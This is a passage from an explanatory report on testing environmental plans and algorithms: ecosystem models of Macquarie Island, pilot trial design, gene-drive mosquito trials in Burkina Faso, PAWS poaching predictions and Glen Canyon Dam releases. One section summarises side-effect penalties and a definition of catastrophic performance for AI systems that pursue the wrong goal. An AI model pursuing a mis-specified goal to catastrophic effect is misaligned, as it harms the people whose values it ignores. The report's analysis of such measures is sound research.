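4. runs the intervention in each, for instance by setting the number of cats to zero
5. reports, for each species, the share of models in which it declines

A much simplified version of Macquarie shows how the shares arise. Removing cats helps seabirds directly by an amount a. It also increases rabbits by an amount b, and each unit of rabbits harms seabirds by an amount c, because rabbits destroy nesting habitat. The net effect on seabirds is a − bc. If a, b and c can each be anything from 0 to 1 with equal chance, the share of models that predict harm equals the average of bc:

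| Assumption about the rise in rabbits (b) | Models predicting harm to seabirds | Models predicting harm to plants |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 25% | 100% |
| A virus keeps it below 0.2 | 5% | 100% |
| No virus, and it is above 0.5 | 38% | 100% |

The plants decline in every model because cats affect them only through rabbits. The size of the decline depends on b, so the modeller should report the size of each change as well as its direction. The result for seabirds depends heavily on the virus, which would have been a good reason to check how secure the supply of the virus was.

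These shares are not probabilities of harm, because the 25 percent depends partly on the choice to draw every number evenly between 0 and 1, just as the pass rates for the Colorado River depended on the choice of futures. An ensemble also cannot show the effects of a species or link the modeller left out. If rabbits could not harm seabirds in the model, no version would predict any harm to the seabirds.

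Qualitative modelling is a related method that relies mainly on the direction of each effect. Ben Raymond, Dana Bergstrom and colleagues used it in 2011 to predict the results of the Macquarie eradication. ACAP's *Modelling the Macquarie Island Pest Eradication Project* reproduces their finding that such models sometimes give consistent results even when many interactions are uncertain. The models supported managers' expectations about the benefits, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Subantarctic islands in the spotlight*. They also showed that non-native redpolls and starlings might multiply once the mammals had gone.

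Native plants and burrowing petrels have since begun to recover, as expected. This is only weak evidence that the method is accurate, because most ecologists would have predicted the same without a model. The redpolls and starlings would be a better test, but Springer reports that a lack of money has hampered systematic study of the island's recovery.

*Predicting the ecosystem-wide impacts of eradication with limited information* (Buckley, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses a version that needs little data and attaches probabilities to such predictions. Forecasting what an eradication will do to a whole ecosystem remains very difficult. For now, the models are more useful for deciding which species to watch than for ruling out harm to any of them.

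### Harm to people

A patrol plan that scores well for finding snares may send rangers more often to places where residents collect food and firewood. Models usually omit these residents, although patrols can do them serious harm. Baka people living near Odzala-Kokoua National Park in the Republic of Congo accused its rangers of beatings and other violence. In 2025 African Parks, which manages the park, acknowledged that human rights abuses had occurred there.

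An algorithm that sends more patrols to the same places could make those abuses more frequent, even though no algorithm caused them. Whether this happens depends on how rangers behave, who supervises them and whether residents can complain safely. A model of snares includes none of these factors, so better predictions of poaching would not prevent the increase. Successful conservation can also put people in danger. Xu and colleagues give the example of growing lion populations, which may come into conflict with nearby communities.

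To monitor such harm, managers could record searches, arrests, injuries and complaints for each community and compare them with the number of patrols. A low number of complaints is poor evidence that residents are safe if they have to complain to the rangers they fear. An independent organisation that visits residents would be more likely to find out about harm.

### Accountability for learned plans

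Asking residents what could go wrong is of limited use if they have no say in the algorithm's objective. *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (Chapman, Scoville and colleagues, 2022) argues that whoever sets up the learning problem has power over the result, even if elected officials make the final decision.

In a fishery, for example, the designer can model only the size of one stock or include the rest of the food web, and can let the plan set yearly quotas or temporarily close particular areas. Each choice leads to a different plan, and officials who see only the finished plan may never learn about the alternatives. Chapman and colleagues accept that designers of any model have this kind of power, but they worry that people find it harder to question a plan from reinforcement learning than one from a simpler model.

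Private companies add to the concern because they own much of the satellite data and computing infrastructure. A company that supplies the tools for designing a carbon tax, for instance, may have a financial interest in which taxes the algorithm can consider.

Under the law of negligence, a victim has to show that the harm was foreseeable. If a fish stock collapses under a learned plan, the developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen it because the plan depended on outside influences during training. Chapman and colleagues fear that developers might then escape liability. They recommend involving affected communities in defining the problem, publishing the code and a record of the training, and deciding in advance who is responsible.

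A developer whose own tests showed that a stock might collapse can hardly claim in defence that the collapse was unforeseeable. This gives developers a reason not to look for side effects. Regulators could remove that incentive by requiring the search or by having someone else carry it out.

The paper's fishery and climate examples are hypothetical, and few managers were using reinforcement learning in 2022. But Rat Island supports the call for better records. Even though no learned plan was involved there, the investigators had to reconstruct important decisions from about 170 emails and 16 interviews.

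### Formal measures of side effects

Computer scientists have tried to make algorithms avoid side effects that nobody has listed. The simplest approach is to subtract a penalty for changing the world:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ d(sₜ, bₜ)

Here r is the usual reward, sₜ is the state at time t, and bₜ is the state the system would have reached without the plan. The function d measures the distance between these two states, and λ sets how much that distance matters. Conservation plans, however, are supposed to change ecosystems. On Rat Island, the penalty would apply to the disappearance of the rats as well as the deaths of the eagles.

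Relative reachability penalises only the loss of options. The algorithm checks whether each state of the system is harder to reach than it would have been without the plan. In the tiger model, an extinct population cannot return, so the algorithm penalises causing extinction but not spending money on surveys. This method suits environmental problems better, because irreversible harm is often the main worry. But a successful eradication is also meant to be irreversible, so the designer would have to exempt it.

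Another measure, attainable utility preservation, gives the algorithm a list of other goals and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them. A dam operator's list might include keeping the river cool, so the algorithm would avoid releases that made this harder, even if its main objective was to generate electricity.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, address a different problem, which is how to tell a catastrophe from a minor harm. Their definition is meant for theoretical work on AI systems that pursue the wrong goal. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

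V ≤ (1 − η) V∅ + η V⊥

V∅ is the baseline value, or how well things would go if nobody deployed the system. V⊥ is the orthogonal value, the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Marklund and colleagues define it exactly using the probability distribution over courses of events that the shortest computer program can describe. In the building game Minecraft, this might mean filling the world with random blocks or with nothing but air, either of which would wipe out a city that a player had spent years building.

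They calculate both values for a simple world, a grid of 48 by 48 squares. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good state people have already reached and 3.7 from the improvements they would make later. The orthogonal value is 0. A system that scores 3.9 is halfway between the two values, so its performance is catastrophic to degree 0.5. A robot that breaks a vase scores only slightly below the baseline.

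The definition improves on comparing a system with the best possible one, because a system can fall well short of the best and still do good. But the definition is less useful for finding side effects, because V averages over everything that can happen and everything people value, so large benefits can hide a serious harm. If people value seabirds highly enough, the Rat Island operation would score above the baseline despite the dead eagles.

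Each measure needs information that environmental managers may not have:

| Measure | What the designer must know beforehand |
|---|---|
| Distance from the baseline | what would happen without the plan, and which changes matter most |
| Relative reachability | what would happen without the plan, and which changes are reversible |
| Attainable utility preservation | a list of other goals, and how each action affects them |
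| Catastrophic performance | what people value, the starting state, and what happens with and without the system, or probabilities for each |

The Macquarie dispute shows how hard it can be to say what would have happened without a plan, even after the fact and with decades of data. All four measures also require a description of the world that includes anything the plan might harm. If a model contained only rats and bait, each measure would give the same result whether the poison killed no eagles or 46.

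## Designing a small-scale trial

A pilot is a trial of the plan in the real environment, limited in area, time or intensity. Its main advantage is that it can reveal harms nobody thought to model. The reservoir model in the previous section could not show that cold water was stopping fish from breeding, because the model did not include fish. Counting fish during a pilot on a real river would probably reveal the harm within a breeding season or two.

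A pilot also shows whether people can carry out the plan and how others react to it. Gate operators may misread the instructions, and poachers may change their routes. Chapman and colleagues describe a "sim2real" gap between how well a learned plan performs in its simulator and in the real world. They warn that reinforcement learning often fits a plan to tiny details of its training, even the units of measurement. A trial at a real dam could quickly expose this problem.

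Pilots are much worse at revealing rare failures, because few rare events occur at a few sites over a few years. A pilot can therefore complement the simulations but not replace them.

### From the question to the way back

A small trial needs a narrower question than "Does the plan work?" The World Health Organization's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) separates effects on mosquitoes from effects on human disease, and states that the effects on disease are expected to be measurable only in large releases. An early trial should therefore measure effects on the mosquitoes. It also helps to write down what the manager will do after each possible result. If every result would lead to the same decision, there is no reason to run the trial.

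Trial sites should resemble the places where managers will later use the plan, including the difficult ones, but safety can require less typical sites. For early mosquito releases, the World Health Organization recommends isolated places, which limit the spread of the insects. But isolation may also make it easier to reduce a mosquito population, because few newcomers arrive to replace the mosquitoes that die.

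**Controls.** Some sites should continue under the old management, with the same measurements, to show what would have happened without the plan.

A trial needs enough sites to detect the plan's effect. Suppose the three-year change in fish numbers varies between rivers with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and the plan adds 20 points to that change. With four rivers under the plan and four controls, the chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level is at best about one in six. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes about 36 rivers in each group. The same is true if the plan reduces fish numbers by 20 points, so a small trial that finds "no significant harm" may have had little chance of detecting harm.

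The trial has to last long enough for the slowest effect that matters to appear. If one year in ten is dry, a three-year trial has only a 27 percent chance of including a dry year. It would have to last 22 years to have a 90 percent chance.

**Measurements.** The trial should measure early signs of change as well as the harms identified in the search for side effects. For genetically modified mosquitoes, the World Health Organization suggests measuring the size of the population and how common the inserted gene is.

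A stopping rule is a condition for pausing or ending a pilot, written down before the pilot begins. Without one, people who have spent years on a plan can keep finding reasons to wait for another season of data. If the pilot could cause irreversible harm, the trigger must be an early warning sign rather than the harm itself.

Frequent checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If analysts test for an effect five times during a trial, each time at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14 percent. It makes sense to require strong evidence before declaring success early but much weaker evidence before pausing for harm, because an unnecessary pause may delay the work by a season, while a missed warning may lead to the loss of a species. The World Health Organization recommends independent monitoring in every phase.

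The manager of a trial needs the equipment, money and authority to restore the old arrangement faster than the harm develops. A dam operator can return to the old release pattern in a day, but if fish failed to breed that spring, their offspring will still be missing from the next generation.

### Passive and active adaptive management

The ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed adaptive management at the University of British Columbia in the 1970s. Managers act, monitor the results, update their models and then choose the next action. In passive adaptive management, they take the action that looks best on current knowledge and learn from the results. In active adaptive management, they value learning in itself, and sometimes choose an action that looks worse now because its results will show which model is right.

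Suppose the current way of running a dam is worth 10 units a year. A new way is worth 14 if one model of the river is correct and 6 if another is, and the manager gives these models probabilities of 40 and 60 percent. The new way has an expected value of 9.2, so a passive manager never tries it and earns 100 units over ten years. An active manager tries it for a year, which is assumed to be long enough to settle the question, and then keeps the better option. The expected total is

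9.2 + 9 × (0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 10) = 113.6

If a bad result also does permanent damage, leaving the river worth only 5 units a year, the expected total falls to 86.6, less than the passive manager's 100. Experimenting on the only river is a poor choice when a mistake can't be undone.

A pilot changes this calculation. If there are ten similar rivers and the manager tries the new way on only one, the expected total is about 112 units per river, even with the risk of permanent damage. This is because any damage is limited to one river, while what the manager learns benefits all ten. The rivers must be similar enough that the result on one helps predict the results on the others.

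Chapman and colleagues report that managers generally prefer the passive form when the stakes are high, and all three programmes they examine are passive. Managers are cautious partly because many of them do not have ten rivers to work with. Two of the programmes are the Tallapoosa River and duck-hunting programmes described earlier. The third concerns the harvest of horseshoe crabs in Delaware Bay, on the American east coast, where migrating shorebirds called red knots declined steeply after the harvest increased. The proposed framework uses monitoring to choose between two models of how the birds depend on the crabs.

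Passive learning can still be useful. The duck programme has substantially changed the weights on its models over about 20 years. But if managers hardly vary what they do, they will learn little about the alternatives from the records.

Chapman and colleagues compare active adaptive management to training in reinforcement learning, when an algorithm explores and changes its plan. They compare passive adaptive management to evaluation, when the algorithm follows the plan it already has.

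The comparison is inexact, because a passive manager still updates the models every year, while an algorithm normally doesn't learn during evaluation. A pilot meant to test a particular plan should usually also keep the plan fixed, because if it changes every season, evaluators can't tell which version passed.

### Before and after, random sites and staggered starts

A before-after-control-impact design separates the effect of a plan from that of the weather by measuring a trial site and a control site both before and after the plan starts. For example:

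| Fish per survey | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| River under the new plan | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| River under the old plan | 50 | 65 | +15 |

The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, 20 − 15 = 5 fish. Looking only at the first river would give an estimate of 20. Comparing the rivers only afterwards would suggest a loss of 5 fish, because the control river had more to begin with.

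The method assumes that without the plan both rivers would have changed by the same amount. Any two rivers change somewhat differently over time, so one pair is weak evidence. Several control rivers and several years of earlier measurements show how large these differences usually are.

Managers tend to pick sites that are easy to reach or have cooperative neighbours, and these might have improved anyway. **Choosing sites at random** removes this bias, but it needs a reasonable number of sites. With one trial river and one control, the trial river will do better half the time even if the plan has no effect. With six rivers, three of them under the plan, those three would rank highest by luck one time in 20. With eight rivers and four under the plan, the chance of this falls to one in 70.

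**Staggered starts** help distinguish the plan's effects from those of other events in the year it begins. The manager divides the sites into groups and starts them in random order, perhaps two years apart. If fish increase in each group soon after its own start, a single wet year or a new fishing law is an unlikely explanation. The delay also lets the manager halt the plan before it reaches every site, and communities may be more willing to serve as controls if they will join the plan later. But if harm takes five years to appear, two more groups will have started before anyone notices it.

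If there is only one site, such as a single large dam, the manager can choose at random which years to use the old plan and which to use the new one. This works for effects that fade quickly, such as changes in water temperature. It works badly for lasting effects, such as the loss of a generation of fish, because damage done by the new plan is then wrongly attributed to the old one.

### A three-year pilot of the reservoir

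Suppose the manager of the imaginary reservoir tries the plan for three years, starting with a full reservoir after a normal year. The table shows the chance of each result under the two rainfall models. It also shows the weight a manager who started at 50 percent would give to the persistent-drought model after seeing each result.

| Result | Independent years | Persistent droughts | New weight on persistent droughts |
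|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 98.1% | 94.8% | 49% |
| Fail | 1.9% | 5.2% | 73% |

A pass is nearly certain under both models, so it gives the manager little reason to favour either one, even though the plan fails more than twice as often over ten years if droughts persist. A failure would be more informative, but it is unlikely and is what the manager is trying to avoid.

Each added site makes a trial only slightly more informative. If ten identical reservoirs had separate weather, the probability that all ten would pass is 83 percent if years are independent and 59 percent if droughts persist. Ten passes would therefore lower the probability of persistent droughts only from 50 to 42 percent. Ten reservoirs in one valley would be little better than one, because the same drought would reach them all.

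Measuring storage and spills gives the manager more information from the same three years. If a dry year is followed by two normal ones, the plan passes, but the storage record also shows the order of the years. That sequence is about 2.2 times as likely if years are independent as it is if droughts persist, so the weight on persistent droughts falls to 32 percent. Spill measurements are useful even in normal years, when a full reservoir should spill 1 unit. If it spills only half a unit, the other half is going somewhere the model doesn't include, such as evaporation.

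A reservoir that silt has reduced from 3 units of capacity to 2 looks just as full as one in good condition and also spills 1 unit in a normal year, so spills would not reveal the silt. The manager could detect it by staging a drought, diverting the inflow around the reservoir for one year. After the usual release of 2 units, a reservoir in good condition has 1 unit left and the silted one has none. Both can still supply the town and the wetland that year, but the manager should have spare water ready in case the next year is naturally dry.

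A staged drought shows how the reservoir and its users cope with a dry year, but not how often dry years occur. To estimate that, the manager would do better to study longer rainfall records from the region, or tree rings, than to extend the pilot.

The pilot also needs a stopping rule. Waiting for a shortage would be too late, so the manager might pause the pilot and arrange to buy water whenever a year begins with 1 unit or less in storage. If years are independent, this rule would interrupt 19 percent of pilots, and only one interruption in ten would have prevented a shortage during the trial. If droughts persist, it would interrupt 13 percent of pilots, and four interruptions in ten would have prevented a shortage. The manager should work out the cost of a pause before the pilot starts, because that determines whether this many false alarms are acceptable.

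### Why small trials mislead

Even a well-measured pilot can give a wrong idea of how the plan will work elsewhere. The pilot sites may be more favourable than most. People also often choose sites straight after an unusually bad year, and such sites tend to improve without any help. Choosing sites at random from all the places where the plan might apply would prevent both errors.

Pilots get extra attention. Scientists visit often, equipment is new and experienced staff fix problems before they grow. Giving the control sites the same visits makes the comparison fairer, but the pilot still only shows how the plan works with unusually good support. A manager could run the final part of the pilot with the ordinary budget and staff to see whether the results hold.

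Some effects cross the boundary of the trial. Suppose a patrol plan is tried in one half of a park, the other half is the control area, and each half starts with 100 snares. The patrols don't reduce poaching overall but move some of it into the control area, leaving 70 snares in the trial area and 130 in the control area. The before-after-control-impact estimate is a reduction of 60 snares, although the park still has 200. Using the control area makes the error worse because the estimate includes the 30 displaced snares twice, once as a decrease in the trial area and once as an increase in the control area. A more distant control area and a count of snares across the whole park would reveal the displacement.

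Other effects appear only at scale. In an earlier section, the reservoir's manager cut the failure rate by buying 1 unit of water whenever the reservoir was short. This would probably work in a pilot, because one buyer can find a seller. If every reservoir manager in the region adopted the same plan, they would all try to buy in the same drought, and there might be no water for sale. Researchers could study this problem with a model of the regional water market, but not with a pilot at one reservoir.

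In the trial with four rivers in each group, the measured effect would have to exceed about 42 percentage points to be statistically significant, more than twice the true effect of 20. Trials of that size that report a significant benefit will therefore exaggerate it. Scaling up only the plans with the most impressive pilot results introduces the same bias as choosing the plan that scores best in a model.

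### Trials that cannot be kept small

A pilot is supposed to limit harm by limiting the plan's reach, which is difficult if the intervention spreads by itself, as a gene drive does. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, and researchers want to spread a gene that reduces the number of mosquitoes carrying the disease. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive raises this to 99 percent or more, according to T-Invariant's *No Mosquito in the Ointment* (2025).

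In a simplified population that mates at random, with q as the share of gene copies that carry the drive, the share in the next generation is

q′ = q² + 2q(1 − q) × 0.99

The first term comes from parents with two copies of the drive, and the second from parents with one. Starting at 1 copy in 1,000, the drive reaches 60 percent of copies after ten generations and 97 percent after twelve. With ordinary inheritance, 0.99 becomes 0.5 and the share stays at 1 in 1,000, or falls if the gene harms its carriers. This calculation assumes that the drive does not harm the insects. A drive meant to suppress them does harm them, which changes how fast it spreads, but a small release can still grow into a large one.

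The World Health Organization sets out four phases for testing modified mosquitoes, and adapts them for drives that can sustain themselves and spread without limit:

| Phase | Most modified mosquitoes | Self-sustaining gene drives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | laboratory and indoor cages | the same, with extra precautions against escape |
| 2 | large outdoor cages, or release at an isolated site | an outdoor cage already counts as the first stage of release where the species lives nearby |
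| 3 | a series of larger open releases, later ones measuring disease | a continuous expansion from small, isolated releases |
| 4 | public use, with monitoring | public use, with monitoring |

To move to the next phase, a project needs satisfactory results on efficacy and safety, approval from regulators and ethics committees, and social acceptance. For gene drives, the most important decision comes before the insects leave the indoor cages. The guidance cites a demanding criterion for that decision. There must be a well-reasoned case that the modified mosquitoes will do no more harm to human health than wild mosquitoes do, and no more harm to the ecosystem than conventional mosquito control does.

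That case has to rest largely on cage experiments, data from the proposed site and mathematical models, because gathering the evidence in a field trial would mean taking the risk. The World Health Organization acknowledges that there are few ways to control or repair harm from a self-sustaining drive. A stopping rule can prevent further releases but may not stop the drive from spreading. Ending a trial early without a specific reason may even be undesirable, because researchers would miss later effects.

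The guidance therefore suggests that, before releasing a self-sustaining drive, researchers consider releasing a version that dies out by itself. This lets them practise breeding, releasing and tracking the insects, and can give regulators some experience. It can't test a self-sustaining drive's ability to spread, which is the reason both for using a gene drive and for worrying about it.

### The suspension in Burkina Faso

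Target Malaria, an international research project with funding from the Gates Foundation, followed this gradual approach in Burkina Faso. In 2019 it released several thousand sterile modified male mosquitoes, which died sooner than unmodified ones, T-Invariant reports. The next step was a strain, also without a gene drive, that produces about 95 percent male offspring in the laboratory. The project planned to move on to gene-drive mosquitoes some years later.

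In July 2025, the national biosafety and environmental agencies approved the release of the male-biased strain. According to Target Malaria (2025), an ethics committee and the local villages had also agreed. On August 11, researchers released about 16,000 males in the village of Souroukoudingan. A week later the authorities ordered the team to suspend its work, and on August 22 the research ministry announced that it had ended the project. Kupferschmidt (2025) reports in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* that researchers killed the mosquitoes in their laboratory and the government sprayed the village with insecticide.

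Accounts of the government's reasons differ. *Burkina* (Patinvoh, 2025) found no clear reason in the ministry's announcement. Kupferschmidt reports that the government cited a lack of public support and concerns about the research. T-Invariant adds that the government called the experiment a threat to sovereignty, and that officials wanted "safer alternatives developed locally". None of these accounts mentions measured harm from the mosquitoes, and a week would have been too short to learn much about them.

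Opponents had objected for years. On the day of the release, a coalition of Burkinabe groups called for the permit to be suspended and the documents behind it to be published. In a press release, the African Centre for Biodiversity (2025), which campaigns against the technology, accused the project of using intimidation to obtain consent. Target Malaria says its work is lawful and that the communities agreed.

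T-Invariant blames much of the opposition on Russian disinformation, and cites fake accounts that in 2024 accused the project of spreading disease. The evidence that disinformation influenced the government's decision is weaker. The researcher it quotes thinks Russian involvement is a reasonable assumption, but says that nobody outside the government knows exactly how it makes decisions. Distrust of foreign medical research also has older causes, including colonial programmes that ignored ethical standards.

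The project in Burkina Faso had every formal approval and still lacked enough political support to continue. Social acceptance is one of the World Health Organization's conditions for moving to the next stage, but agreement from the villages and regulators was evidently not enough to secure it nationally. Nakkazi (2025) reports in *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa's malaria research* that scientists in Uganda, who had hoped to build on the project's data, now face delays, higher costs and changes to their own field studies.

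The government could end this trial because the mosquitoes carried no gene drive. Even if some survived the insecticide, their modification should fade over generations. SciDev.Net's *Malaria control* (2026) reports that gene-drive research was still only nearing Africa in November 2026. If those 16,000 insects had carried a self-sustaining drive, the order to stop might have come too late. The World Health Organization considers such drives unlikely to stay within national borders and advises regional agreement before a release. Burkina Faso has six neighbours, and a drive released with one neighbour's consent could spread to a country that had refused it.

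## What field trials have shown

Computer scientists have tested poaching predictions in two Ugandan parks and a Cambodian wildlife sanctuary. On the Colorado River, managers have experimented with water releases from Glen Canyon Dam since 1996, and in 2024 and 2025 the proposed hourly schedules came from an optimiser. Some of the best-known figures from these trials do not come from a fair comparison.

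### How PAWS works

The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) predicts where rangers are likely to find snares and other signs of poaching, then plans patrol routes from those predictions. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) divides each park into one-kilometre squares and its history into periods of two or three months. For each square, the model uses features such as rivers, roads, villages and animal density, along with the distance rangers patrolled there in the previous period.

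The model learns only where rangers found poaching. Even in the places they visit, they can miss well-hidden snares, as *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018) explains. The chance that a square enters the records as poached is

P(found) = P(poaching) × P(found | poaching, patrol effort)

Suppose poachers set snares in half the squares in each of two areas. Rangers patrol the first area heavily and detect 80 percent of the snared squares, but patrol the second lightly and detect 20 percent. Their records will show poaching in 40 percent of squares in the first area and 10 percent in the second. A model that treats these records as the true extent of poaching will rate the first area four times as risky, and rangers who follow it will go back there.

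To reduce this bias, PAWS combines several versions of the model, each trained without "nothing found" records from squares with little patrolling. It keeps every record of a snare, because a snare proves poaching however short the patrol was. In tests on past records from Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, the version the researchers later took into the field ranked a square with detected poaching above one without any about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

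The route planner chooses patrols that start and end at a ranger post and maximise the sum over all squares of

g(c) − β g(c) ν(c)

Here c is the distance patrolled in a square, g(c) is the predicted chance of finding poaching there, and ν(c) is the uncertainty of that prediction, scored from 0 to 1. The number β, also from 0 to 1, sets how strongly the planner avoids uncertain squares.

Xu and colleagues report that taking uncertainty into account increases the detection of snares by 30 percent on average. This figure comes from scoring a cautious plan and an ordinary plan with the cautious formula above, not from a field trial. The cautious plan is defined as the one that scores highest on that formula, so it was almost certain to score higher. The field tests covered only the predictions, because rangers were given areas to visit instead of routes to follow.

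### Early tests in Queen Elizabeth National Park

The first field test, in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park, lasted a month. Rangers visited areas the model selected and found three sets of snares, which was better than 91 percent of past months, according to *AI for Social Impact* (2020). Even without a model, about one month in eleven would go that well. Xu and colleagues call the test inconclusive because it had no control group.

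In the second test, rangers went to 27 areas over eight months, some with high predicted risk and some with low. They found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked in the high-risk areas. This is much better evidence, because it compares areas over the same period and allows for the distance walked. But only 9 percent of the areas were high-risk, so the result depends heavily on a few places.

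### Murchison Falls and Srepok

The next tests added a medium-risk group. At Murchison Falls, which covers about 5,000 square kilometres, the researchers chose two-by-two-kilometre blocks that rangers had rarely patrolled. In Cambodia's Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary, which is nearly as large, they chose five three-by-three-kilometre blocks for each risk group. They did not tell the rangers which risk group each block belonged to.

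| Test | Predicted risk | Squares patrolled | Patrol distance | Squares with poaching found | Per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, November 2017 to March 2018 | High | 54 | 269 km | 23 (43%) | 8.6 |
| | Medium | 55 | 115 km | 12 (22%) | 10.4 |
| | Low | 23 | 58 km | 3 (13%) | 5.2 |
| Srepok, December 2018 to January 2019 | High | 42 | 104 km | 14 (33%) | 13.5 |
| | Medium | 40 | 111 km | 5 (13%) | 4.5 |
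| | Low | 36 | 84 km | 0 | 0 |

In both parks, the share of squares where rangers found poaching rises with predicted risk. But at Murchison Falls, rangers walked about 5 kilometres in each high-risk square and only 2 to 2.5 in the others, and longer searches find more poaching. Per kilometre walked, they found poaching slightly more often in the medium-risk areas than in the high-risk ones. This rate understates the model's performance, because a square counts only once however many snares it holds, so repeated patrols of the same square add little to the count. The model's actual performance probably lies between the two results.

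Xu and colleagues take the extra walking as a sign that the model matches the rangers' judgement. It may also mean that the rangers would have found many of these places without the model.

Srepok provides stronger evidence because patrol effort per square was similar in all three groups. A second round there in February and March 2019 gave nearly the same result for high-risk areas, with poaching in 7 of 22 squares. The differences between risk groups were statistically significant in both parks, but the calculation assumes the squares are independent. The squares lay side by side in blocks, and one poacher's line of snares can cross several of them, so the true uncertainty is larger.

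### Snares found and animals saved

In the first month at Srepok, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with two or three hundred in an average month. This comparison has the same weakness as the first Ugandan test, because it sets one month against earlier months. The sanctuary had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016, and the test took place in the dry season, when rangers can cross rivers that block their way for the rest of the year.

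Some of the snares probably came from outside the test blocks. Rangers found poaching in 32 squares that month, while the comparison included only 19 such squares over two months.

The tests showed that the model can rank rarely patrolled places by how likely rangers are to find poaching there, which is useful to a park with 72 rangers but is only the first step towards protecting wildlife. The tests did not count animals or measure whether poaching declined. Xu and colleagues describe each removed snare as potentially one animal's life saved, but a snare costs a dollar or two at most, so a poacher can easily replace it.

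The number of snares found is also an ambiguous measure of success. It can rise because rangers search better or poachers set more snares, and fall because patrols deter poachers, poachers move elsewhere, or rangers miss more snares. PAWS plans routes to maximise the expected number of snares found, so a plan that deterred all poachers would receive the lowest possible score.

In *Learning and Planning Under Uncertainty for Wildlife Conservation*, a talk at the Harvard workshop, Xu (2022) calls deterrence "key" and distinguishes it from displacement. Xu presents newer planning methods that account for poachers' responses, divide patrols between known hot spots and unexplored areas, and prioritize vulnerable species. The field results are still those from Srepok. The talk also describes a plan to offer PAWS in more than 1,000 protected areas through SMART, the software rangers use to record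 their patrols.

The model will be harder to extend to parks with fewer records. Srepok had 43,269 patrol observations over six years, while Royal Belum in Malaysia had 824 over three months. A good result at Srepok is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would work at Royal Belum.

To test whether PAWS reduces poaching, managers could randomly assign ranger posts to follow either its routes or the rangers' own. A separate team would search randomly chosen squares across the whole park, with equal effort in each, before and after the trial. This would reduce the detection bias and show whether poaching had moved elsewhere in the park. Xu and colleagues note in their white paper that randomised trials in conservation can be too expensive or impractical, but ranger posts already plan new patrols every few months, so the main extra cost here would be the survey.

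### Floods to rebuild sandbars

Glen Canyon Dam traps the sand that once replenished the beaches of the Grand Canyon. In spring 1996, managers released a flood of 45,000 cubic feet (about 1,270 cubic metres) per second for a week. They believed sand had been building up on the riverbed for years, and they expected the flood to lift it and leave it along the banks.

The sandbars grew within days, but much of the sand came from the lower parts of existing bars, and many of the new deposits eroded within months. The riverbed held far less sand than the amount used in the prediction. The flood cost roughly $2.5 million in lost hydropower, mainly because water bypassed the turbines.

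The comparison of the sandbars before and after the flood was convincing because nothing else could have raised them by that much in a week. Surveys of where the sand came from showed why the benefit did not last. Managers responded by timing later floods to follow storms that wash new sand into the river from its tributaries. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Record of Decision for Glen Canyon Dam Long-Term Experimental and Management Plan* (2024) updated the timing rules again to reflect newer research on sediment.

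### Cold water against smallmouth bass

The same decision approved an experiment to stop smallmouth bass from breeding below the dam. Smallmouth bass are a sport fish that eat young native fish, including the humpback chub. They live near the warm surface of Lake Powell. As the lake fell, the surface dropped towards the turbine intakes, which began to draw in warmer water and more fish. In 2022 the water leaving the dam reached 21°C, and bass bred in the river below.

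Mihalevich and Hines (2025), in *LTEMP SEIS Cool Mix Flow Summary Report*, explain that the experiment was based on the prediction that bass start to spawn once the water has stayed at about 16°C for several days. Managers therefore planned to add cold water from deep in the lake whenever the river's daily average temperature exceeded 15.5°C for three days in a row. They measured this at river mile 61, about 77 miles below the dam, to protect the chub's main habitat. The cold water had to pass through tubes that bypass the turbines.

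The "cool mix" ran from July 9 to November 18, 2024. About 894,000 acre-feet (1.1 cubic kilometres) bypassed the turbines, nearly a third of all the water released in that time.

### An optimiser's schedules in a real river

The experiment was also a field trial of an algorithm that plans a sequence of decisions. The Western Area Power Administration (WAPA), which sells the dam's electricity, used an optimiser developed with Argonne National Laboratory to propose how much water to send through the turbines and the bypass tubes in each hour of the week. The optimiser accounted for electricity prices, demand, the planned daily release and limits on how fast the flow could change. It used a table of past conditions to estimate how much the river would warm as it flowed downstream.

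The two agencies repeated the same steps every week:

1. On Monday, the Bureau of Reclamation sent WAPA the current temperatures of the turbine and bypass water, and the optimiser produced two to four schedules.
2. On Tuesday, Reclamation staff ran these schedules through river temperature models, using a 16-day weather forecast.
3. On Wednesday, the agencies chose a schedule, or a modified version if none kept the river cool enough.
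4. On Saturday, the dam's operators began to follow it.

For the first week, WAPA proposed three schedules, with average bypass flows of 1,766, 2,095 and 3,280 cubic feet per second. The temperature models showed that only the largest flow would keep the river cool enough, so managers chose that schedule. It sent cold water through the bypass tubes from 10 p.m. to 2 p.m. and left the valuable afternoon and evening hours for generating power.

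The check was not fully independent of the schedule, because Reclamation had built the optimiser's table by running one of the same river models on weather from 1990 to 2023. An error in that model's physics would therefore have affected both the schedule and the check. The second model was a better safeguard because it was statistical and other researchers had developed it.

Actual temperatures still exceeded the target on 14 days after the releases began. Mihalevich and Hines attribute this to unexpected weather and to the effort to use as little bypass water as possible. If a schedule only just meets a temperature limit in the model, the river will often exceed that limit. Managers usually corrected the problem in the next week's schedule, but once, in late September, they increased the planned bypass flow without waiting for the next schedule.

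The trial does not show how much money the optimiser saved, because the agencies did not alternate optimised weeks with weeks on a simpler schedule. WAPA nonetheless thought the savings were probably worth the effort.

### What happened to the fish

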